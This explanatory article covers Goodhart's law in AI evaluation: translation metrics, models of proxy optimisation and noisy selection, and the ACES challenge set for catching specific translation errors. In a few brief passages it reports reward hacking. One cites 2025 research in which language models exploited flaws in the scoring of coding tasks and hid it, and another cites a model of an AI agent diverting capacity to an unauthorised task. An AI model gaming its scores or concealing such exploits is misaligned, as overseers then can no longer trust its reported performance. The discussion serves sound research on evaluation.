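# Why no single metric captures every kind of error in AI systems: Goodhart's law and challenge-set evaluation

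## What does a single score measure, and what is Goodhart's law?

Developers of AI systems cannot read all their systems' output, so they rely on metrics. A metric is an automatic procedure that gives an output, or a whole system, a number meant to represent its quality. Researchers use metrics to report progress and choose between versions of a model, and sometimes train the model on the metric directly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. In AI, the worry is that a system can improve on its metric while keeping or gaining errors that barely affect the score. Researchers look for such errors with challenge sets, which are test sets that check for specific kinds of mistake separately.

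For example, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had a machine translation model produce a pool of English versions of a German sentence and used a metric to pick the one most similar to the rest. In the German sentence, someone called Green left a band in 1970, three years after its founding. chrF++, a metric that counts shared characters and words, picked "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970". COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings, picked "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", which is smoother English but has the wrong year. At the time, COMET was among the metrics that agreed best with human judges.

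### Proxies, averages and kinds of error

COMET's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives a medical example. Researchers searched patient records for the best predictors of a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest, though none of them makes sense as a risk factor. The records contained billing codes for strokes rather than the strokes themselves, and a patient gets such a code only by having access to a doctor, going to one and getting the right tests. The model had therefore largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

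Most published figures are also aggregate scores, meaning single numbers averaged or summed over many examples, categories or tests. Averaging loses information even when each individual score is right, because a system that occasionally drops half a sentence can get the same average as one that is slightly clumsy throughout. To tell the two apart, one has to count errors by category (a named kind of mistake, such as omission, addition or a wrong number). A metric's blind spot is an error category to which it responds weakly or not at all. The Green sentence shows a failure of the proxy rather than of averaging, because COMET misjudged a single sentence.

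Sometimes a score combines properties that are not on the same scale. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, discuss the explanations that AI systems give for their answers. An explanation can be plausible to a reader, and it can be faithful to how the system reached its decision. If the system is replaced with one that decides differently, but the explanation stays word for word the same, the explanation is just as plausible but no longer faithful, so no single number can track both properties.

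### From monetary targets to a general law

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. The Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people would hold. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for £M3, a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank came to prefer £M3 as its main gauge. It also used the result as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that interest rates would be enough to control money growth. A new regime without the controls followed in 1971.

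Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down, although the one for M1 held. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new regime. Banks now competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back in a bank, which inflated £M3 regardless of what was happening to prices. Similar estimates failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned that pattern into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975.

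Even Goodhart has worded the law in different ways. His 1997 version states, without qualification, that the regularity on which a government relies for control will collapse. His encyclopedia entry on the subject, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In the entry, Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold.

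The best-known version of Goodhart's law came from outside economics. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability, extended the idea to every measure that becomes a target. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, in a paper on audit in British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was thinking of examinations, where a given result separates candidates less well the more it becomes an expectation.

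Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it omits his "tend to" and his mention of a regularity. Goodhart meant a relationship between two quantities that economists had observed under one set of conditions and that failed under another. For AI metrics, the corresponding regularity is the correlation between a score and human judgement. Researchers mostly estimate that correlation on outputs that nobody has selected for scoring well, and it is an open question whether it still holds after such selection.

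### Training as the pursuit of a metric

Thomas and Uminsky argue from textbook definitions that AI is especially exposed to Goodhart's law. On the standard account, a program learns when its performance at some class of tasks, as measured by a performance measure P, improves with experience. Training a neural network means finding parameters θ that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ). The measure is therefore the target from the first step, even if nobody misuses it. An engineer cannot train a network in this way without something to minimise, whereas a central bank can decide not to steer by a monetary aggregate. Because computers are very good at optimising, Thomas and Uminsky expect the usual harms of over-reliance on metrics to be worse in AI than elsewhere.

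Much of their evidence concerns institutions. When the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, or kept patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported this. Examples closer to AI include essay-grading software that gives high marks to computer-generated gibberish if it contains enough sophisticated words.

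The argument from definitions establishes that some measure is the target, but not that the evaluation metric is. The cost function that a network minimises in training is usually not the metric in the results table. For example, a translation model typically learns by raising the probability of human translations, and researchers use a metric such as COMET only later, to compare finished systems. Amrhein and Sennrich name two ways the metric can become a target. Developers can use it as a reward during training or, more slowly, base one design choice after another on its scores.

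Schuff and colleagues studied ten systems from a public leaderboard for question-answering systems that also select the sentences supporting their answers. The leaderboard's scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations and became less informative the more they were used. The researchers call this initial evidence, which seems right for a sample of ten systems.

### How people and metrics judge translations

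Machine translation is a good field for studying this because a bilingual reader can check every output against its source text, and the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics with human judgements since 2008. The metrics fall into a few families.

Lexical metrics count what a machine translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU, from 2002, counts matching sequences of words, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. These metrics take little compute, and anyone can see where a score came from. But they are crude, since replacing a word with its opposite can lower a BLEU score exactly as much as replacing it with a synonym.

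Neural metrics compute the score with a neural network, usually one trained to predict human ratings. COMET, for example, turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, combines them, and passes the result through a final layer that outputs the predicted rating. Neural metrics agree with human ratings better than BLEU does, but a COMET score doesn't show what was wrong with the translation.

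Reference-free metrics, also known as quality estimation, need only the source and the translation, so they are useful where no human translation exists, as with Marathi at WMT in 2025. References still help where they are available, according to the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025).

An LLM judge is a large language model that someone prompts to score or compare outputs. It may work with or without a reference.

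These methods can disagree widely about the same text. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports correlations between metrics over about 14,000 paragraph-level scores for each language pair. From Czech to German, two LLM judges (Command A and GPT-4.1 with the same prompt) correlated at 0.73, but the Command A judge correlated with xCOMET, a neural metric, at only 0.40. From English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the correlation between xCOMET and the GPT-4.1 judge was practically zero, and the organisers used chrF++ for that language. These correlations don't show whether two metrics respond to different errors or whether one of them is mostly noise.

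To settle that, one needs people. WMT has collected human ratings in three ways, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a description of two evaluation systems from Google, sets out:

| Method | What the rater does | Scale | Coverage at WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Gives one overall score; mostly non-experts | 0 to 100, higher is better | Nearly 50 language pairs, 2015–2023 |
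| MQM | Marks each error with a category and a severity | 0 to 25, or uncapped in recent years; lower is better | Seven language pairs, from 2020 |
| ESA | Marks error spans and severities, then gives an overall score | 0 to 100, higher is better | From 2024 |

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) matters most here because it supplies the names of the error categories. Its accuracy errors include addition (the translation contains something the source does not), omission (the translation leaves out something in the source) and mistranslation. Fluency errors, such as bad punctuation, are a separate group that human raters penalise less. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, connect this difference with the damage an inaccurate translation can do in a hospital or a court.

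An MQM score is still a total, so a translation with an omission can get the same score as one with a wrong date. The annotators' marks record the difference, but it is missing from the training data of a metric trained only on the totals. Google's researchers trained the metric MetricX-25 on direct assessment and MQM scores, and trained a separate system, GemSpanEval, on the marked error spans.

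Evaluating a metric is called meta-evaluation, and it usually means checking how well the metric agrees with human judgements. System-level meta-evaluation checks whether the metric ranks whole translation systems as people do, while segment-level meta-evaluation checks whether it scores individual sentences or paragraphs correctly. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a study of segment-level methods, treats MQM scores as the ground truth. Its data from WMT 2024 cover 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 segments for each language pair.

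So a metric's reputation also rests on an aggregate score. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, object that averages over large test sets don't show how well a metric handles different types of error. If wrong years are rare in the test set, a metric can miss all of them and still agree with people almost as closely.

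### Two claims that need separating

People who invoke Goodhart's law in this area often run together a claim about metrics and a claim about systems.

Moghe and colleagues ran 50 metrics on ACES, a challenge set covering 68 kinds of translation problem, and found that none was best at detecting every error category. This is an empirical finding rather than a mathematical limit, so someone may still build a metric that beats all its rivals in every category. Even that metric could miss many errors. For example, it could catch more wrong numbers than any other metric and still miss most of them.

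The claim about systems is that a system optimised for one metric can neglect the error categories that metric misses. This does not follow from the claim about metrics. Suppose a metric responds weakly to wrong years. Tuning a translation system to it may still reduce the number of wrong years, because changes that improve translation in general may also make the system better at copying dates. Neglect can occur only if some outputs gain more on the metric from smoother wording than they lose from the wrong year. Whether such outputs exist, and how often optimisation leads the system to produce them, depends on the system as well as the metric.

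The claim about systems therefore needs a causal argument, and ideally a comparison in which only the target changes. Goodhart could roughly compare £M3 with M1, but the end of lending controls affected the two measures differently, and the 1973 oil shock disturbed everything at once. The Green sentence comes from a cleaner comparison, in which the translation model stayed the same and the translation got the year wrong when COMET replaced chrF++ as the target. Because this is a single sentence, it cannot establish how often this happens.

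## Why can a score rise while some kinds of error get worse?

A score can rise while one kind of error gets worse if reducing different kinds of error draws on the same limited resource and the metric gives one kind too little weight. When developers train a translation system, that resource may be the network's capacity, its training data or their own time. They face a similar trade-off when they use a metric to pick one translation from a pool, because they can keep only one candidate, and the highest-scoring one may have the smoothest wording but the wrong year.

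### A worked example

Suppose that three kinds of error matter in a translation system, and that its developers have one unit of effort to divide between them, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. Quality in category i is qᵢ = √xᵢ, which means that the first bit of effort in a category helps much more than the last. True quality G is a weighted sum over the categories, and the metric M is a sum with other weights:

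G = 0.5q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.2q₃

M = 0.7q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0q₃

Category three, say wrong numbers, is a complete blind spot because its weight in the metric is zero.

If the developers split their effort equally, quality is √(1/3), or 0.577, in every category. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so G and M are also 0.577. The developers then optimise M. Taking effort away from category three doesn't lower M, and adding it to either of the other categories raises M, so they move all of it. They divide their effort between categories one and two so that a little more would add the same amount to M in either. The quality of each category is then proportional to its weight in M.

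| Division of effort | x₁, x₂, x₃ | q₁, q₂, q₃ | Metric M | True quality G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Two-thirds of the way to the metric's optimum | 0.674, 0.215, 0.111 | 0.821, 0.463, 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.616 |
| Nine-tenths of the way | 0.794, 0.173, 0.033 | 0.891, 0.416, 0.183 | 0.748 | 0.607 |
| Metric's optimum | 0.845, 0.155, 0 | 0.919, 0.394, 0 | 0.762 | 0.578 |
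| True optimum | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 0.811, 0.487, 0.324 | 0.714 | 0.616 |

Full optimisation raises the metric from 0.577 to 0.762. Overall true quality ends almost where it began, at 0.578, but quality in category three falls from 0.577 to 0. Even someone who could measure true quality directly would miss this loss if they compared only the totals before and after.

The best possible division also takes effort away from category three, whose quality falls to 0.324. A decline in one category is therefore not in itself evidence of a mistake, since that category may matter less than the others. However, M keeps rising even after shifting more effort starts to lower true quality. If the developers move in a straight line from the equal split to the division that maximizes M, both M and true quality rise for about two-thirds of the way. Over the last third, M rises by another 0.048 while true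 quality falls by 0.038.

Giving a category a small weight in the metric is not much better than giving it none. With weights of 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, category three would end up with a quality of only 0.07.

A metric like M can arise without anyone being careless. Suppose a neural metric learned its weights from human ratings of systems in which categories one and three always had the same quality. For those systems, 0.5q₁ + 0.2q₃ equals 0.7q₁, so M agrees with G perfectly. M and G disagree only when someone moves effort from category three to category one, which optimising M leads developers to do.

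### Agents with several tasks

Economists studied this problem long before it came up in AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its main example is the proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

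In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂), at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂), but it observes only a noisy measure of t₁. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on that measure. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate for the school is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the C terms are second derivatives of the cost. The sign of C₁₂ matters most. It is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. In that case, the best bonus is smaller and can be negative. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the school should reward basic skills more strongly because the unmeasured skill improves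 too.

The most extreme result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The result assumes that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and that the contractor cares only about the total effort required, not which task it goes to. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all the effort to punctuality, so the best bonus is zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

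A fixed wage works in this model because people do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Training has no equivalent because it requires something to minimise. The advice applies better to choosing between finished systems, where developers can ignore a small difference in score.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent whose objective combines a firm's expected profit with a proxy score from an unauthorised task. The agent diverts capacity to that task until the profit lost by diverting another unit equals the gain in the score. Because the objective still includes profit, some useful work can survive, unlike category three in the example above.

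### Proxies that leave something out

The result for category three holds well beyond the particular weights and square roots in the worked example. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. A cost function C(s) also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

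They prove that if the system settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value. To see why, suppose one of them is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly frees resources and leaves the proxy unchanged. Spending those resources on an included attribute raises the proxy, so the original state did not maximize it.

The shared resource makes this swap possible, and complete optimisation ensures that the system makes every such swap. The proof does not depend on the weights on the included attributes, so the omitted category would still end up at its minimum however developers reweighted the categories that the metric already covers.

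Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that having an omitted attribute at its minimum is not necessarily bad, but their main theorem gives a condition under which it is. For any level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then lowers utility to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

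They illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a constraint like the one in the worked example, where the squares of the three qualities add up to 1. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, with 5 units of each. Fully optimising a proxy of revenue and engagement gives 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In their simulations, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

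In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the main theorem only shows what would happen if the lowest values were low enough, and they may not be. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. That is a serious restriction for translation, where a system cannot do worse at translating numbers than getting them all wrong.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. When the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy must make things worse. In the worked example, the highest true quality possible with nothing in category three is 0.583. A system that starts from the equal split, at 0.577, fails the condition and finishes very slightly better than it began. A better system,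 starting at 0.616, meets the condition and ends up worse after being tuned to M.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Even a metric with the right weights makes mistakes. Suppose M = G + noise, where the noise is independent of G. Translations with very high scores will then tend to be good, but the metric will also tend to have overrated them. How much this matters depends on how often the metric makes very large errors.

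Noise that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, does little harm to selection by a metric. If quality is also normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with the metric over all candidates, the correlation among the top 1% by score is only about 0.54. The metric ranks these candidates less reliably because their scores are so similar that noise accounts for more of the differences between them. Selecting them by score still works well, since their true quality is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for all candidates, compared with 2.7 if the metric were perfect.

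El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If α is the fraction of candidates kept and ε is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of quality, the correlation is eventually roughly 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). Keeping the top 0.01% instead of the top 1% doubles the logarithm, which divides this expression by only about 1.4.

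Heavy-tailed noise is more dangerous. Noise is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose a score of 10 can come from quality 5 plus noise 5, or from quality 0 plus noise 10. If quality and noise are both standard normal, the even combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the lopsided one. If quality stays normal but the density of the noise falls as 1/x⁴, the lopsided combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the even one, so the highest scores come mostly from huge errors.

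*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of candidates above a threshold returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises toward infinity. If the noise instead has a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

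Before selection reaches that limit, the top scorers can be worse than candidates with merely good scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, with noise that follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, expected quality first rises, then falls sharply to what it would be without selection. Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and quality turns negative. A poor candidate needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the score tends to overshoot. For example, with a threshold of 4 and a noise density that falls as x to the power −3.5, candidates of quality 0 that pass have an average score of 6.7, while those of quality 1 average only 6.

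For noise of this kind, they suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than ε can be counterproductive. By this rule, even a metric with a correlation of 0.99 should not be used to keep fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

There is little evidence on whether real metrics have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers during training. They used the models to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one model's results on random sequences were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because the researchers observed the rewards, not the errors, and it covers only two models, neither of them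 a translation metric.

### When the noise depends on quality

The limit theorems assume that noise is independent of quality, and a blind spot breaks that assumption. In the worked example, the gap between the metric and true quality is M − G = 0.2(q₁ − q₃), which is largest for systems that do well in category one and badly in category three. Selecting for a large gap therefore favors poor quality in category three, which it would not do if the gap were random.

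Selecting for high scores can be harmful, rather than just useless, when the distribution of errors depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the top scorers falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes according to what happens as selection on M gets ever stricter:

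| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among top scorers | Expected G among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Goes to its minimum |

The terms have changed meaning slightly since the 2024 paper, in which a weak effect meant a correlation near zero and a strong one meant a negative correlation. The new definitions give more weight to the goal itself, which is what people care about. Normal noise is benign under these definitions because the top scorers' quality continues to rise, even though the metric stops being informative among them.

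This remains true when quality and noise are jointly normal but correlated. If a and b are their variances and c is their covariance, the expected quality of candidates above a threshold m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for large m. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, meaning the metric is positively correlated with quality. Expected quality therefore keeps rising with the threshold, even though quality and noise are dependent.

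In their other example, the noise is heavy-tailed and low-quality candidates are more likely to have very large errors in their favour. The expected quality of the top scorers approaches zero, the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. They chose this distribution to make a point, and nobody has shown that a real metric follows it. The essay-grading software that rewards gibberish is at least a rough counterpart.

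### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can destroy the relationship between a proxy and a goal. They note that these often occur together. The models above don't match these four ways one to one.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. In the simple model, the metric M equals the goal G plus normal noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric, but only the shortfall of G relative to M is unavoidable, and G can still rise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats this variant as the easiest to handle because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected shortfall. That is reasonable for normal noise. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic* also places the heavy-tailed results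 in this category, and no correction can recover information that the highest scores don't contain.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been an approximation that worked in ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The metric that learned a zero weight for category three is a case of approximation, because leaving the category out caused no error as long as it moved together with category one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* also classifies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as extremal Goodhart.

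Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a system instead of selecting from what it already produces. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which more informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and a language model trained on that reward then writes longer answers that are no better. Choosing the longer of two ordinary answers might still work, because the longer one is often more informative.

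Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers are an example, since the school changes their incentives and they respond in their own interest. The two economists mention a 1989 case in which a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out of its experiments because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate their reward on purpose. That reason is now less convincing. Neth cites research from 2025 in which language models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and obscured that they were doing so.

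None of the other three variants requires an opponent. A translation system can become less accurate on numbers through ordinary training, without any intent to deceive.

### When is optimising a proxy harmless?

Optimising an incomplete metric does no harm if the omitted category improves along with the included ones. Suppose a single skill governs categories one and three in the worked example, so that q₃ always equals q₁. Then M and G are the same function, and maximising M also maximises G. This is the extreme form of the case where C₁₂ is negative and teaching basic skills makes the rest easier to teach. A milder case would be a translation system that copies dates more reliably as it improves in general.

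Neglecting a category that deserves no resources is also harmless. In an example from Neth, utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Each unit is worth twice as much when spent on y, so maximizing the proxy leads to the best possible state.

With spare resources, the categories no longer compete for effort. If each of the three had its own unit of effort, the developers could raise q₁ and q₂ to 1 without affecting category three. True quality would be at least 0.8, regardless of q₃. But the developers would have no reason to improve category three, so its errors would stay as they were while the score rose.

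With limited resources, developers can get a similar effect by rejecting any change that affects an omitted category. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay constant and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. This requires knowing what the omitted attributes are and being able to check them. Adding metrics helps with this only if one of them covers an omitted category.

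The remaining condition is mild optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and weights them correctly, and the system wastes no resources, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements. In the worked example, categories one and two are the most sensitive at the equal split, so M covers the right ones and the early gains are real, even though M's weights are wrong. Nine-tenths of the way to the metric's optimum, a little more effort is worth about twice as much in category three as in category one, so the developers should have changed the metric by then.

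Neth points out that anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a proxy. It is less demanding to stop when overall quality starts to fall, but the fall can be hard to notice. In the worked example, true quality falls by only about 0.01 between the two-thirds and nine-tenths marks, while quality in category three drops from 0.333 to 0.183.

It can also be hard to tell whether optimisation has been mild. Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small distance from the original. That model behaves like the original nearly all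 the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. They prove only that such models exist, and they think training is more likely to produce a different kind of model. Capping the reward rules such models out, but it doesn't prevent errors from increasing in a category whose weight is zero.

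## How does a challenge set measure each kind of error separately?

Errors that are rare in practice are also rare in an ordinary test set. The makers of a challenge set therefore choose a category of error, such as omission, and collect or write enough examples to measure it on its own.

Moghe and colleagues trace challenge sets to a 1990 paper by King and Falkedal, which examined how acceptable machine translations were in different subject areas. Later sets covered problems such as ambiguous words, pronouns and gender bias. These sets tested translation systems, which requires only source sentences containing the difficulty and a way to tell whether the system handled it. Testing a metric is harder because it outputs a number, and nobody can say what the right number is. The usual solution is a contrastive pair, two translations of the same sentence, only one of which contains the error.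 The metric should give the translation without the error a higher score, and anyone can check this regardless of the metric's scale.

WMT introduced a task on contrastive challenge sets for metrics in 2021. In the current version, participants called Breakers write and submit the sets, and metrics developed by participants called Builders score them along with the main test data. The Breakers then get the scores back to analyse.

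### One item from ACES

Each of the 36,476 items in ACES has the same five parts. This one tests for addition:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source (German) | In den letzten 20 Jahren ist die Auswahl in Uptown Charlotte exponentiell gewachsen. |
| Reference | In the past 20 years, the amount in Uptown Charlotte has grown exponentially. |
| Good translation | Over the past 20 years, the selection in Uptown Charlotte has grown exponentially. |
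| Incorrect translation | The same as the good translation, but with "the selection of child-friendly options" |
| Phenomenon label | Addition |

The German sentence doesn't mention children. The metric scores each translation separately, and its input includes neither the label nor any indication of which translation is correct. Without the reference, the same item can be used to test reference-free metrics.

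The reference is in odd English because of how Amrhein and colleagues made the item. They started from FLORES-101, a collection of 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia that professionals had translated into 101 languages. A script removed a random phrase from the source sentence, and a translation model translated both the full and the shortened version. The researchers kept a pair only if deleting words from the longer translation produced the shorter one exactly. For an addition item, they also deleted the phrase from the reference. The incorrect translation in the table is therefore a good translation of the original German sentence, but it became wrong when the script removed the mention of child-friendly options from the source.

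For an omission item, the source and reference stay complete, and the incorrect translation is made from a shortened source. In one example, a French sentence describes a tornado as a column-shaped whirl of low-pressure air, and the incorrect translation leaves out "column-shaped". Both translations mistakenly call the tornado an "air turbine", so that error gives neither an advantage. In many ACES items, the good translation is similarly imperfect and only has to be better than the incorrect one. This is closer to how metrics are used in practice than a comparison with a perfect sentence would be.

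### From 68 phenomena to ten categories

Each item has a label for one of 68 phenomena, which the researchers group into ten top-level categories. Most of the categories come from the accuracy branch of MQM, but the researchers added real-world knowledge and wrong language. Punctuation is the only category that concerns fluency.

| Category | Example of the error | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "of child-friendly options" inserted | 999 |
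| Omission | "column-shaped" left out | 999 |
| Mistranslation | "August" for November | 24,457 |
| Untranslated | The source sentence copied unchanged | 1,300 |
| Do not translate | The song title "The Toxic Waltz" put into German | 100 |
| Overtranslation | "BMW" for a word meaning car | 1,000 |
| Undertranslation | "vehicle" for a word meaning car | 1,000 |
| Real-world knowledge | "attacked" for murdered, where the good translation has "died" | 2,948 |
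| Wrong language | A Catalan translation where Spanish was wanted | 2,000 |
| Punctuation | Commas deleted | 1,673 |

The mistranslation category is so large that the researchers divide it further. Discourse errors (3,698 items) involve pronouns and connecting words such as "while". The hallucination group (10,270 items) contains wrong numbers, names, dates and units, as well as nonsense words. The remaining 10,489 items include ambiguous words, idioms translated word for word, and phrases in the wrong order.

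Scripts produced most of the items by swapping month names, changing digits, deleting punctuation and replacing nouns with more general or more specific ones from WordNet, a database of English word relations. People wrote or corrected the items that needed judgement, including the idioms, the song titles and most of the real-world knowledge category. In one idiom item, the German source has an expression that literally means "I only understood train station". The incorrect translation keeps the train station, while the good one uses "it was all Greek to me".

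Some items are designed so that a metric needs particular information to judge them correctly. In one German source sentence, the manager fires a female baker. The English word "baker" does not mark gender, so the reference translation is "The manager fired the baker". One candidate translation adds "female" and the other adds "male". Both fit the reference equally well, so only a metric that uses the source can reliably identify the correct one.

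Other items vary the difficulty while the error stays the same. In 2021, WMT had tested wrong numbers by changing a number in an otherwise good translation, which Amrhein and colleagues considered too simple. They made three levels for numbers and names. One source sentence lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album, and the error replaces Madonna with "Garza":

- At the easiest level, the two translations are identical except for the name.
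- At the middle level, the incorrect translation is the reference itself with the name changed, and the good one is worded slightly differently from the reference.
- At the hardest level, the incorrect translation is still the reference with the wrong name, but the good one has quite different wording: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though".

A metric that mostly measures resemblance to the reference can pass the easiest level but fail the hardest one. A challenge set with only the easiest items would make such a metric seem good at catching wrong names.

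The researchers kept items that existing metrics already handled well. These easy items can show whether a new version of a metric has become worse at something the previous version could do, which a set of only unsolved problems would not reveal.

### Marking where the error is

A correct preference doesn't show that the metric found the error. It may have scored the incorrect translation lower for an unrelated reason, such as its length. Some newer metrics mark the words they treat as wrong. To test directly whether these metrics find the error, Moghe and colleagues extended ACES into SPAN-ACES, which marks the location of the error in every incorrect translation. In the Charlotte item, the marked words are "of child-friendly options". For an omission, an empty pair of tags shows where the missing words should be.

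Rules automatically marked the words containing the error in 34,514 of the items, usually by comparing the incorrect translation with the good one or with the reference. Professional translators and linguists marked the rest by hand. In a trial on 100 examples, four of the researchers independently marked exactly the same words for 90 of 110 errors (82%). Most disagreements were slips, such as marking one word too many.

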